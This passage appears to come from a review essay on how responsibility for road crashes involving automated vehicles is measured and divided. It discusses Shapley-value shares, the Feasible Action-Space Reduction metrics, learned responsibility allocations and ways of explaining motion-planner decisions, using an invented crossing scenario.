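In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate shares of responsibility for three crashes in a driving simulator, based on scenarios from the US road safety regulator. For each moment before a crash, they work out how likely the crash would have been if some of the vehicles had taken their safest available action while the rest acted as they did. They assume that every vehicle drives as safely as possible from the next moment on. They sum the probabilities over all the moments, apply the Shapley value and scale the results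 so that the shares add up to 1.

In one crash, two cars drive side by side and one hits a stationary pedestrian. That car has a share of 1 and the other has 0. In another, a car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while a third vehicle drives nearby. The car and the motorcycle each have a share of 0.5, because either could have avoided the collision by stopping. In the last, a vehicle leaving a petrol station merges into a truck. The merging vehicle has a share of 1, because in the model the truck could only continue in its lane.

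The equal split for the U-turn would surprise many drivers, who expect someone making a U-turn to wait for oncoming traffic. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out law and custom. The truck's share of zero also depends on the decision not to let it brake. The pedestrian could not have received a share, however they behaved, because they are not an agent in the model.

Computation time grows quickly with the number of vehicles. The two-vehicle crashes took up to 3 seconds to analyse, and the three-vehicle crash took 88, on a road divided into only eight cells. For larger cases, Niu and colleagues propose first discarding every vehicle that could not have reduced the risk by changing its own action alone. This saves time but brings back the problem with overdetermination, because if two vehicles each made the crash certain, the filter could discard both. They also say their method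 does not yet handle a chain of collisions that begins when a leading vehicle brakes abruptly.

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, use responsibility to train automated cars instead of to judge crashes. Their cars learn to merge from a motorway slip road among simulated human drivers. A learned model generates eight possible futures for each action that a car could take, and the average of the two worst is the action's tail risk. The car is responsible only for risk in excess of a safe reference policy:

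excess = max(0, risk of the actual action − expected risk under the reference policy)

The calculation is separate for each vehicle at risk, so a car cannot offset danger to one vehicle by making another safer. Cars with more responsibility have to reduce their risk more at the next training step.

The reference policy is a more cautious version of the car's current policy. It multiplies the probability of each action by *e*^(−*β* × risk), with *β* set to 1 in the experiments, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This makes the standard lenient for reckless cars. Suppose pulling out has a risk of 2 and waiting a risk of 0. If a car usually pulls out 90% of the time, its reference policy still does so about 55% of the time, and pulling out counts as an excess of 0.9. For a car that pulls out only 10% of the time, the same manoeuvre counts as an excess of nearly 2. That may be acceptable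 in training, where each step only has to improve on the last, but it would be perverse in a dispute between the two cars' owners.

Teng and colleagues tested the system on a 520-metre simulated road with four to ten vehicles, about half of them automated. They ran 300 tests at each traffic density and counted a test as a success if every vehicle on the slip road merged and none crashed. They compared the full system with seven other methods and with a version that gave every automated car equal responsibility.

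| Traffic | CARGO | Best other method on each measure | CARGO with equal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 88.0% / 2.0% | 83.3% / 2.3% | 59.3% / 7.0% |
| Medium | 50.7% / 2.7% | 48.3% / 5.7% | 49.7% / 5.3% |
| Dense | 31.0% / 4.7% | 18.7% / 10.7% | 13.0% / 6.7% |

*Success rate / crash rate, from Teng and colleagues.*

Unequal responsibility helped, and in dense traffic it did so mostly by keeping traffic moving. Average speed was 22.0 m/s, compared with 13.9 m/s with equal responsibility, while the difference in crash rates was within the variation between runs. Even the full system failed to complete the merge without a crash in more than two-thirds of the dense-traffic tests.

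Good training results do not show that the responsibility scores were correct. Teng and colleagues did test an earlier step, working out which vehicle influences which. They simulated three vehicles that shared a hidden preference. The second sometimes copied the first, and the third sometimes copied the second. When copying was fairly common, the system almost never found an influence that was not there. When copying happened only 10% of the time, it wrongly found that the first vehicle directly influenced the third in 68% of cases. The system treats human-driven cars as part of the environment, so it gives them no responsibility scores.

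### How far the shares depend on the model

The main objection to shares is that they depend on the reference behaviour and on the model, so an analyst can change them without changing any facts about the crash. For example, the robot at the crossing has a 25% share under Mu and Najib's definition. Its share would be zero under Niu and colleagues' definition, because when the robot gave way, everyone else still had time to avoid the crash by driving safely. That definition would probably assign most or all of the responsibility to the van driver, who could still have stopped in time by braking a little under a second after the car did. Both methods use the Shapley value, but they differ in what they assume the others would have done.

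The shares also depend on how contributors are counted. If the passenger and her proxy count separately, and both the policy and the prediction were necessary for the crash, there are five equal shares of 20%. The car's side then has 40% of the responsibility for the same crash, instead of 25%.

Even the description of the outcome can change the shares. Mu and Najib claim that a broader description never reduces anyone's share, so long as the broader outcome was avoidable, but this seems wrong. If two cars with perfect brakes both drive into a junction and crash, each has a share of ½ in the crash. Broadening the outcome to "car 1 entered the junction", which includes every such crash, raises car 1's share to 1 and reduces car 2's to 0.

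One could reply that the Shapley value is not arbitrary. Triantafyllou and colleagues cite H. Peyton Young's 1985 proof that it is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, non-contributors get none, and each agent's share depends only on what that agent adds and never falls when that amount rises. But the proof takes the values of *v* as given, and the disagreement about the robot is about what those values should be.

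A more convincing reply is that every standard of fault needs a reference. The RSS verdict on the van driver also depends on the chosen parameters, and Xiao and colleagues' three reference drivers did not always give the same result. A regulator could choose the reference behaviour for shares in advance, as regulators already do for automated lane-keeping. Investigators could also report a range. At the crossing, the robot's share would range from zero to a quarter and the van driver's from a quarter to nearly all, which at least supports the conclusion that the van driver contributed no less than the robot.

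Ranges like these may be good enough for an engineer deciding what to fix first but are too wide for an insurer dividing a bill. A fixed reference would narrow them, but the regulator would then have to decide what a careful cyclist does when a car approaches a crossing. For someone who never agreed to the car's plans and could not have known about them, that decision may affect the result more than the formula does.

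## Measuring how road users restrict one another

To divide responsibility for a crash, an analyst has to say what each party could have done instead. That was easy in the desert puzzle, where either enemy could have left the canteen alone. Road users have no such neutral option, because even a car that stops in its lane affects the drivers behind it.

In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) designed a measure for this situation. They consider a road user causally responsible for another's movements to the extent that it takes away the other's safe options. The measure also applies when there is no crash, as in near misses and ordinary competition for space. One of their opening questions, similar to the invented crossing, is who is responsible if an automated vehicle brakes abruptly for a child and ends up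 in a rear-end collision.

### Counting safe moves

George and colleagues call the measure Feasible Action-Space Reduction (FeAR), and first defined it on a grid. In each time step, an agent can stay where it is or move one to four cells in any of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it does not lead to a collision. The score of agent *i* towards agent *j* is

FeAR = (*n*₀ − *n*) / *n*₀

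where *n* is the number of feasible moves that *j* has, given what everyone else actually does, and *n*₀ is the number that *j* would have if *i* alone had made its default move instead. A tiny constant in the denominator keeps the formula working when *n*₀ is zero, and scores cannot go below −1 or above 1. An agent with a positive score is "assertive", because it leaves the other fewer options than its default move would. An agent with a negative score is "courteous". A score of 1 means that the agent has left the other with no safe move at all.

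The default move, or *Move de Rigueur*, is the move that a norm prescribes for an agent in a given situation. It takes the place of "not acting". The defaults must prevent collisions if everyone follows them. An agent that makes its default move scores zero towards everyone else.

In the simplest example, two agents stand in a lane with one empty cell between them. If agent 1 stays, agent 2 has six feasible moves, since it can move one cell left, stay put, or move one to four cells right. If agent 1 moves one cell right, it fills the gap and agent 2 has only five. With staying as the default, agent 1's score is (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17. If agent 2 also moves one cell right, agent 1 has five feasible moves instead of four, so agent 2's score is −0.25. The table gives these scores under other defaults.

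| Default for both agents | Agent 1's score towards agent 2 | Agent 2's score towards agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| Move one cell right | (5 − 5)/5 = 0 | (5 − 5)/5 = 0 |
| Move two cells right | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 |

The agents move in the same way in every row, but the result depends on their default behaviour. If the default is to stand still, agent 1 is restricting agent 2. If the default is to move two cells per step, agent 1 is holding back and agent 2 is in the way. George and colleagues intend this dependence because they want the measure to reflect norms, but they concede that it is hard to define defaults for every situation. They also assume that all agents know their defaults, which may not be true of a cyclist.

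An agent's score can also depend on what third parties do. In an example with three agents at an intersection, agent 1's score towards agent 2 fell from 0.7 to 0.4 when agent 3 waited instead of crossing, although agent 1 did the same thing both times. But the score does not depend on how the affected agent responds, so a car that corners a pedestrian gets the same score whether or not she jumps clear.

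Responsibility-Sensitive Safety blames drivers who depart from the proper response, whereas FeAR gives credit for departures that leave others more room.

### Continuous movement

In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) replaced the 17 moves with accelerations in any direction, up to a maximum, because real road users do not move in whole cells. They assume that each agent's acceleration stays constant over a short time window. They divide the possible accelerations into small patches, count a patch as feasible only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision, and add up the feasible patches. This total replaces the number of moves in the formula.

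In the main example, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down for it. The default for both is to keep the same speed and direction. The robot scores 0.3 because its turn leaves the pedestrian 30% less room to choose, and the pedestrian scores −0.1 because slowing down leaves the robot 10% more.

Speeding up can be less assertive than slowing down. In an example with crossing paths, an agent that slowed down scored 0.1 because it stayed in the other's way longer, and one that sped up scored −0.2 because it got out of the way sooner. The cyclist at the invented crossing also sped up, so she might have been clearing the car's path rather than blocking it.

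In another example, which resembles a rear-end crash, one agent accelerates into another that is slowing slightly. The agent behind scores 0.5 and the agent in front 0.2. George and colleagues hold each agent responsible for its own movements to the extent that the other left it room to choose. This splits responsibility evenly for the front agent's collision and 80:20 for the rear agent's, with the rear agent bearing the larger share. They suggest that treating each vehicle's collision separately could help distribute the costs of the damage, which may differ between the vehicles.

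A proxy could also use the scores to plan ahead, but it would need a way to combine its effects on different people. If it minimised its average score, it could make up for cornering one pedestrian by giving several others a little more room. Minimising its highest score would instead protect whoever was worst affected. In an eight-agent scene, George and colleagues found that choices like this can lead to very different actions.

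### When two road users block the same way out

These scores fail in cases of overdetermination. George and colleagues describe an agent standing still between two others that both accelerate towards it. The middle agent has no safe move left, yet the other two both score zero, because if either had stayed put, the other would still have hit it.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, solve this by changing several agents' actions at once. In the group formula, *n*₀ is the number of moves the affected agent would have if everyone in the group had made their default moves.

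Their main example is a robot crossing among seven pedestrians on a grid, with standing still as everyone's default. The robot and pedestrian 7 block the same two moves of pedestrian 2. If only the robot had stood still, pedestrian 7 would still have blocked them, and the reverse is also true. Suppose that pedestrian 2 has ten moves left. The scores are then

- robot alone: (10 − 10)/10 = 0
- pedestrian 7 alone: (10 − 10)/10 = 0
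- both together: (12 − 10)/12 ≈ 0.17

Individual scores show the robot restricting only three of the seven pedestrians. Group scores show it restricting all of them.

The researchers distinguish three basic types of influence. An agent has *solo* influence if it scores above zero alone. Agents have *coupled* influence if each scores zero alone but the group scores above zero, like the robot and pedestrian 7. An agent has *mediated* influence if it scores zero alone but raises the score of a group that already restricts somebody. For example, agent 1 may take away one of agent 2's moves alone, while agents 1 and 3 together take away two. Agent 3's effect appears only when agent 1 is out of the way. A group can also have coupled influence that another group mediates.

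George and colleagues have not yet combined group scores with continuous movement, but a simplified calculation shows how this might work at the invented crossing. Suppose that the cyclist should have yielded, so her default is to wait and the car's is to hold its speed. The calculation covers only movement along the road over the next three seconds, and the van driver can choose any constant acceleration from −7 to 2 m/s². It also assumes that if the car had not braked, it would have hit the cyclist at the spot where it actually stopped. In these models, agents stop where they collide.

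| Who follows their default | Accelerations that keep the van clear | Score towards the van |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −7 to −3 m/s² | – |
| Car only (it hits the cyclist and stops) | −7 to −3 m/s² | Car: 0 |
| Cyclist only (the car still brakes) | −7 to −3 m/s² | Cyclist: 0 |
| Both | −7 to 1.3 m/s² | Car and cyclist together: 0.52 |

The car and the cyclist therefore have coupled influence on the van. But if the cyclist had priority, her default was to cross and the car's was to brake for her. If that default was to brake as hard as the car did, both followed their defaults and all these scores are zero. So someone has to settle who had priority before calculating the scores.

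The robot scores zero either way, because it was standing still and had made its agreement with the car before the time window began. The short window also excludes the van driver's earlier choices. If the van had been 20 m behind the car instead of 12, the joint score would have been only 0.36. The van driver's tailgating therefore makes the car and the cyclist look more responsible for the outcome, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety counts it against the van driver.

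### Ranking the influences

Holding everyone in a group responsible could implicate people who contributed nothing. To find the smallest groups that matter, George and colleagues sort the agents that restrict a given agent into tiers:

1. Set aside every agent with a negative score, since it gives the affected agent more room.
2. Test the remaining agents one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes and so on. If an agent or group adds to the restriction that earlier tiers already impose, put it in the current tier and stop testing its members.
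3. After trying every group size, start a new tier with the agents that are left, and treat everyone ranked so far as a single group.
4. Stop when a tier stays empty.

In one example, agent 6 restricts agent 1 by itself, and agents 2 and 3 do so as a pair, so all three are in the first tier. Agent 4 adds to the restriction only in combination with them, so it is in the second tier. Agents 5 and 7 add to it only as a pair, and only when combined with all the others, so they are in the third tier.

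The procedure overlooks the part an agent plays in blocking a move if it frees two moves but helps a neighbour to block a third, because that agent drops out at step 1. The first tier also treats slight and severe restrictions as equal. George and colleagues suggest using the tiers to find the relevant agents and then, if necessary, dividing penalties among them with the Shapley value. Calculating Shapley values directly means considering 2^*k* combinations for *k* agents, and the tiers may reduce that work.

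In the robot scene, the group method found 14 more influences than the individual scores, counting each affected agent separately. Its rankings also agreed closely with rankings by Shapley value, with a Kendall's tau between 0.93 and 1 for all eight agents, where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair. This agreement suggests that the tiers are a good shortcut. However, both rankings come from the same group scores, so their agreement does not show that either one matches what a court or a bystander would say.

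George and colleagues then simulated eight agents at an intersection in three scenarios. Each scenario had 50 runs of five steps, or 250 cases. In the "aggressive" scenario, agents started in random places and pushed across. In the "directed" scenario, they started on the left, crossed gently to the right and slowed down. In the "random" scenario, they started in the same places but moved in any direction.

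The group method found the most additional influences in the aggressive scenario and the fewest in the random one. It found more when the affected agent was close to the others. At larger distances, it found none in the directed and random scenarios but still found some in the aggressive one. Individual scores are therefore least reliable when several road users are competing for the same space, which is also when people are most likely to argue about responsibility.

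These agents did not learn or react to one another, and staying still was the default, so even walking across an empty stretch of pavement counted as a departure from it. George and colleagues say that the discrete moves and non-adaptive agents limit how far the results apply to real traffic. They recommend using the scores to select cases for closer study, which would include examining what people knew and intended. They also suggest that agents able to coordinate could choose joint actions that restrict others as little as possible. The car and the robot could in principle have used this approach to check how their agreement would affect the cyclist.

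### Learning who usually gives way

Other researchers take their norms from recorded behaviour. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) used recordings of Boston traffic to learn how drivers share the work of avoiding one another.

Their method uses a control barrier function, a formula that is positive when a situation is safe and zero at the limit of safety. Here it is the smallest distance there would be between two vehicles within the next second if both kept their speed and heading, minus a required 0.4 m. The smaller this margin is, the more slowly the vehicles may reduce it. In this study, they could reduce it at a rate of at most half its current value per second, so a pair with a 4 m margin could reduce it by at most 2 m/s, and a pair with a 1 m margin by at most 0.5 m/s.

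Both vehicles affect the margin, and the constraint does not determine which of them should act. Cosner and colleagues split the duty evenly, then add an adjustment for each vehicle, positive if that vehicle has to do more than its even share. The adjustments must add up to at least zero; otherwise part of the duty would belong to nobody. A neural network estimates them from a map and the vehicles' positions and speeds. Many adjustments would fit the same recordings, because an observer cannot tell whether a driver slowed down by choice or out of necessity. The researchers therefore favour the strictest adjustments that the recorded drivers still satisfied.

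The network learned that a driver is more responsible for avoiding a car in front than one behind, and that a car stopped at an intersection should not interfere with one already crossing. Cosner and colleagues then used the learned adjustments to restrain a simulated car that accelerated too readily. They compared three ways of dividing responsibility across 120 ten-second scenarios.

| Division of the duty | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score |
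|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst of other drivers | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Split evenly | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| Learned from recordings | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

The learned division looks best overall, but the safety evidence is weak because, with 120 scenarios, these figures probably represent one violation versus three. Recorded human driving also broke the learned constraint slightly more often than the even-division constraint (9.5% versus 8.1%).

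Cosner and colleagues also analysed two crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of a second car, which kept accelerating and hit it. They judged the turning car irresponsible, but the second car broke its constraint by much more just before the crash, so they called it "ultimately culpable". They admit this reading is subjective. A lawyer would also want to know who had priority, but the researchers leave explicit traffic rules to future work.

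Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired action. Each agent has a weight, and the agents choose the safe actions that minimise the weighted sum of their squared departures. A lower weight means more responsibility. If two cars have weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and affect the gap between them equally, the first makes about three-quarters of the adjustment.

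One driving-simulator study had pairs of people swap lanes within a short distance, with no rule about who went first. Overall, the slower driver tended to give way to the faster one, and a model trained on the data learned this pattern. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, which driver yielded varied, and the model assigned them equal responsibility in every position. An even split can therefore mean either that both drivers usually adjusted or that only one did each time, but not always the same one.

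Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, use a model that predicts a range of possible responsibility allocations instead of a single one. They trained and tested it on recordings of real traffic and report strong predictive performance. But the recordings contain no correct responsibility values, so they tested whether the allocations reproduce the drivers' movements. This requires assuming what each driver wanted to do. If a driver who seemed to give way had intended to slow down anyway, the allocation would be wrong even if it predicted her movement perfectly.

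Only some of this work has gone beyond simulation. George and colleagues tested all three versions of FeAR on invented scenes. Cosner and colleagues learned from real traffic but controlled cars only in simulation. The 2024 study by Remy and colleagues used synthetic data and people in a driving simulator, and their 2026 study added recordings of real traffic.

### From habit to duty

There is some reason to base the standard for how people ought to yield on how they do yield. Traffic depends on people doing what others expect, so a driver who ignores a local custom can create danger without breaking any written rule. People can also follow a standard drawn from their own behaviour, but they cannot always keep a safe distance calculated to the nearest metre.

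But the simulator study shows the problem with inferring responsibility from behaviour. If slower drivers usually give way to faster ones, a model trained on their behaviour will assign slower drivers more responsibility for avoiding a crash. An aggressive driver could then cite other people's caution as evidence that they should have made room. Proxies that learned the same habit would also yield to aggressive drivers, and future recordings would seem to confirm the norm. Similarly, if a pedestrian steps back from a fast car, a recording of her movements would not show whether she was afraid of it or accepted that it should go first.

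George and colleagues argue that learned allocations cannot ascribe responsibility for past interactions because they do not explicitly consider the philosophical notion of responsibility. But FeAR's default moves can create the same problem. In one of their examples, the defaults come from a model of pedestrians' natural tendency to avoid one another, which would still leave a need to explain why people ought to move that way.

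Habits are good evidence of what a proxy should expect and what a driver could have foreseen, but turning a habit into a duty requires a further reason. There is a good reason to hold the driver behind more responsible, since that driver can see the gap and control it, but it is hard to think of a reason to favour whoever is going faster.

The duty to avoid a collision could also be divided by ability. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) describes a way to do this for robots, based on how strongly each can accelerate away from the other, without assigning any robot more than it can physically do. This seems sensible for robots with a common owner, but on a public road it could require a nimble cyclist to make way for a heavy truck even when she had priority.

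## The view that each proxy should explain what drove its decision

Someone who knows only that the car bears a quarter of the responsibility for the crash at the crossing still doesn't know what to change. The passenger may want to know whether her instruction to be assertive made the car approach too fast. An engineer may want to know whether the problem was the car's prediction about the cyclist. Answering these questions requires examining how one proxy, the car, made its decision.

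Jansen wants proxies to explain which of four sources drove a behaviour: a safety constraint, the delegation policy, inferred behaviour or a negotiated compromise. Jansen mentions this in one sentence, as a possible research direction, and gives no algorithm. However, research on motion planners, the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed, has already produced much of what an algorithm would need. The algorithm would have to test whether a constraint changed the manoeuvre, replan with one input replaced, and log each input with its time and origin.

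### Testing whether a constraint mattered

Many motion planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, score them and pick the best. If the safety limits are separate from the rest of the score, an analyst can switch them off, score the same candidates again and see whether the planner picks a different one. If it picks the same one, the limits did not drive the choice.

The planner in *Mosaic* (2026) has a suitable structure because it multiplies each candidate's score by a "safety gate". A candidate that scores zero on collisions, for example, can never beat a safe one, and comfort and progress affect only the choice among the remaining candidates. But the planner also gives time to collision a weight of 7 in the ordinary score, compared with 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. If that weight made a car slow down, the test would classify the decision as unconstrained, and a report would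 attribute the car's caution to preferences. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of the score count as safety constraints before anyone can interpret the report.

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, report the influence of rules without comparing candidates. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a trajectory. They train it with six rules, which cover collisions, lanes, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. For each rule they calculate a "pressure":

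pressure = log(1 + *g*/*κ*)

Here *g* measures how sharply the penalty for breaking the rule responds to a slight change in the trajectory, and *κ* scales the rules so they can be compared. A small neural network learns to estimate these pressures so the car can report them along with each plan.

Training with the rules made the planner safer on a set of difficult scenes. Its collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10, while its progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07. To evaluate the explanations, Ye and colleagues compared each rule's pressure with the corresponding risk over the next few seconds. They report that the pressure was consistently higher when the risk was higher.

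Pressure is therefore a useful warning, but it does not establish what drove the manoeuvre. The penalty is almost flat when a trajectory comfortably satisfies a rule, so a car that brakes early and leaves plenty of room may report almost no collision pressure, even though it braked to avoid a collision.

### Replanning with one input replaced

The same approach works for the other three sources. The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) considers up to 40 candidates per scene, which combine different accelerations, lane positions and routes. It averages each candidate's penalty over several forecasts of the surrounding traffic, weighting collisions at 100, clearance at 10, and progress and comfort at 1 each. An analyst could keep the candidates and weights, replace only the forecast, and see whether the planner's choice changed. Changing the weights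 instead would test the delegation policy, and removing the other proxy's promise to wait would test an agreement.

People often ask why a vehicle did one thing instead of another. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a method for answering such questions about ships that avoid collisions automatically. If the human supervisor asks why the ship did not turn to port, the method finds the port turn with the lowest penalty among the planner's own candidates and compares its penalties with those of the chosen manoeuvre. The passenger at the crossing could similarly ask why the car did not slow for the cyclist. She might learn that the best slower approach was rejected mainly because of the delay, which the car was meant to avoid under her policy.

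These comparisons are less reliable if other road users would have reacted to the alternative. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, address this with a method called CEMA:

1. Roll the scene back to a point before the decision.
2. Simulate 100 ways in which it could have continued.
3. Compare the simulations in which the car made the same decision with those in which it did not.

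CEMA identifies two kinds of reason for an automated car's decision. It finds the car's goals by comparing average results, such as time to the destination, with and without the decision. It also uses a simple statistical model to find which movements by other vehicles best predict the decision. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the automated car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA's explanation is that changing lanes saves time because the other vehicle is slower and is about to turn. Its explanations agreed with experts' in all four test scenarios. In the scenario above, it still found the main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles to 20.

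CEMA's explanations can include only causes that its designers have listed. These include acceleration, relative speed and turning, but not a passenger's instructions or an agreement with a robot. Developers could add both, provided the simulations included cases with and without them.

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model choose what to simulate. Their system, AXIS, can remove a vehicle or change how it acts, then use the result to choose the next simulation, for up to ten rounds. They tested it with five language models on ten driving scenarios, each with at most five vehicles. Average correctness was between 0.23 and 0.64 points higher on a five-point scale than when the same models worked without a simulator.

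These gains are weak evidence because another language model judged the explanations. The researchers also used its scores to pick the best round from each AXIS run, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. For three of the five models, the AXIS explanations left the judge less able to predict the car's next action.

### Recording where each input came from

An investigator can replay a decision only with a record of what the planner knew at the time. For the invented crossing, a useful log might look like this:

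| Time before braking | Input | Origin | What the car would have done without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | Be assertive in light traffic | Passenger's instruction | Approached more slowly |
| 4 seconds | The car goes first | Agreement with the robot | Slowed early for the robot |
| 2 seconds | The cyclist will yield | Car's prediction | Slowed early for the cyclist |
| 0 seconds | Do not hit the cyclist | Safety constraint | Continued at 8 m/s |

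The last column comes from replanning, and without it the log would list everything the planner knew but not what made a difference.

*MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format for an assistant that advises the driver of a partly automated car but does not control the car. Each piece of advice has separate entries for legal rules, the vehicle's limits, the driver's preferences and the context, and must cite its evidence. An automatic checker treats breaking a legal rule as the most serious fault, followed by exceeding the vehicle's limits, ignoring the driver's preferences and ignoring the context. In one test, a driver who preferred an active style was parking in heavy traffic. The assistant treated the preference as conditional and advised the driver to watch the surrounding gaps.

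This ranking helps separate a principal's wishes from the limits on them. But a language model writes the entries along with the advice. The checker can confirm that a cited rule or observation exists, but not that it changed the advice. A proxy's planner should instead record its inputs as it uses them, although investigators would still need a way to verify the record.

### Two questions about the crossing

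The safety constraint explains why the car braked. Without it, the car would have carried on and hit the cyclist.

If someone asks why the car had to brake so hard in front of the van, the other three sources matter. Suppose that the car's company replays the approach many times in simulation, varying what the cyclist and the van driver do. The safety constraint stays on throughout. The company either keeps each of the other inputs or replaces it:

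- the policy (D), with a cautious default;
- the prediction that the cyclist would yield (H), with a warning that she might not;
- the agreement with the robot (N), with no agreement.

The table gives invented probabilities that the van hits the car.

| Inputs kept as they were | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| D | 0.02 |
| H | 0.05 |
| N | 0.01 |
| D and H | 0.10 |
| D and N | 0.03 |
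| H and N | 0.09 |
| D, H and N | 0.20 |

Together, the three inputs raise the risk by 0.19. The policy's Shapley share of this increase is

⅓(0.02 − 0.01) + ⅙(0.10 − 0.05) + ⅙(0.03 − 0.01) + ⅓(0.20 − 0.09) ≈ 0.052

| Input | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this input is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.052 | 0.11 |
| Prediction | 0.097 | 0.17 |
| Agreement | 0.042 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.19 (before rounding) | 0.38 |

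The right-hand column adds up to twice the actual increase because the inputs are more dangerous in combination. Replacing either of two inputs removes any risk that depends on both, so the column counts that risk twice. It counts the risk that depends on all three inputs three times. Adding each input alone to an otherwise cautious car gives increases of only 0.01, 0.04 and zero, which together leave out nearly three-quarters of the actual increase.

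The right-hand column is still useful to an engineer who can fix only one thing, because it shows that a better prediction would reduce the risk by 0.17. The Shapley shares are better for dividing the whole increase among the inputs.

The result also depends on which outcome the company measures. If the company also switched the safety constraint on and off, it would find that the constraint increased the risk of a collision with the van, because the car would not have braked without it, but greatly reduced the risk of hitting the cyclist. A report that gave only the effect on the van would make a sensible safety rule look like a fault.

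### When the sources affect one another

The calculation assumes that the company can replace one source without changing the others, which may be unrealistic. The car might have secured the agreement only because its policy made it press for priority. Replacing the policy would then remove the agreement too, and the risk would fall from 0.20 to 0.05 instead of 0.09. If the agreement has no effect without the policy, the policy's Shapley share rises from 0.052 to 0.065, the prediction's falls to 0.090 and the agreement's falls to 0.035. The company would have to replay the negotiation as well as the driving to find out which figures are right.

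Predictions can similarly depend on the car's own plans. For each candidate trajectory, the planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* gives more weight to the forecasts that fit that trajectory. This is reasonable, because a cyclist may respond differently to a fast car and a slow one. But an assertive policy can then change what the car expects the cyclist to do, and a log that attributed the result only to "inferred behaviour" would omit the policy's role.

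Jansen's policy may also contain predictions about what she wants, because her proxy would learn part of it from her reactions. If the proxy learned to approach crossings at 8 m/s because she had never objected, its behaviour came partly from her instructions and partly from a prediction. The log could record her typed instruction and the learned adjustment separately, and the company could replace them one at a time, but the company would still have to decide whether never objecting counts as an instruction.

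The car's prediction about the cyclist has the largest share, but this does not make the cyclist the main culprit, because the calculation replaced the prediction, not her conduct. To find out whether the prediction was poor, the company could replace it with the one a well-tested predictor would have made from the same camera images. If that predictor also expected her to yield, better software of the same kind would not have helped.

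### Combining one proxy's account with the others

Even a full explanation of the car's decision would not divide responsibility for the crash among the car, the robot, the cyclist and the van driver. In the simulations, the cyclist and the van driver are part of the conditions the car faces, so neither can receive a share of responsibility.

Combining the two kinds of calculation would count the agreement against both companies. Under Mu and Najib's definition, the car's share of responsibility for the crash was 25%. Splitting that share in the proportions above would assign about 7% to the policy, 13% to the prediction and 5% to the agreement. But the robot's own 25% was also for its part in the agreement. Counting the agreement against both companies might be fair, since both proxies made it, but the arithmetic does not justify doing so.

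The robot's company could produce its own report, which would probably name the agreement as the main reason the robot waited. Adding the two reports would count the agreement twice and still leave out the cyclist and the van driver. The reports are better used as evidence in a calculation that covers all the road users than as a replacement for it.

### Whose reasons a manoeuvre satisfies

Knowing the source of a decision does not reveal whether it took proper account of the people it affected. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose scoring each possible trajectory from several people's points of view:

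score = *B* × Σ *wᵢFᵢ*

*Fᵢ* is how well the trajectory satisfies person *i*'s reasons, averaged over its duration, and *wᵢ* is that person's weight. The factor *B* is largest when everyone has equal weight and is zero if anyone's weight is zero. *B* is the same for every trajectory, so as long as everyone has some weight, it cannot change which trajectory ranks first.

In their example, an automated car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal but the opposite lane is empty. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and does not want a car behind her for long. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but the ranking changed considerably with the weights.

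The surprising preference for a close pass depends heavily on how the researchers modelled these reasons. A long wait counts against the car twice, once for the driver and once for the cyclist. The cyclist's score at any moment also falls by about 18% for each metre the car is too close, and by the same amount for each second too long that it has followed her. Many cyclists would presumably rather have a car follow them for another second than come a metre closer.

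At the crossing, such a score could show that the car's brisk approach suited its passenger but disadvantaged the cyclist. A planner could also use the score while the car is driving. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a system in which human reasons trigger replanning.

The scoring method comes from the theory of meaningful human control. The theory holds that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it affects, and that its behaviour should be traceable to a suitably informed person who can answer for it. The score measures only responsiveness, so a manoeuvre could satisfy everyone's reasons fairly well even if nobody can answer for it.

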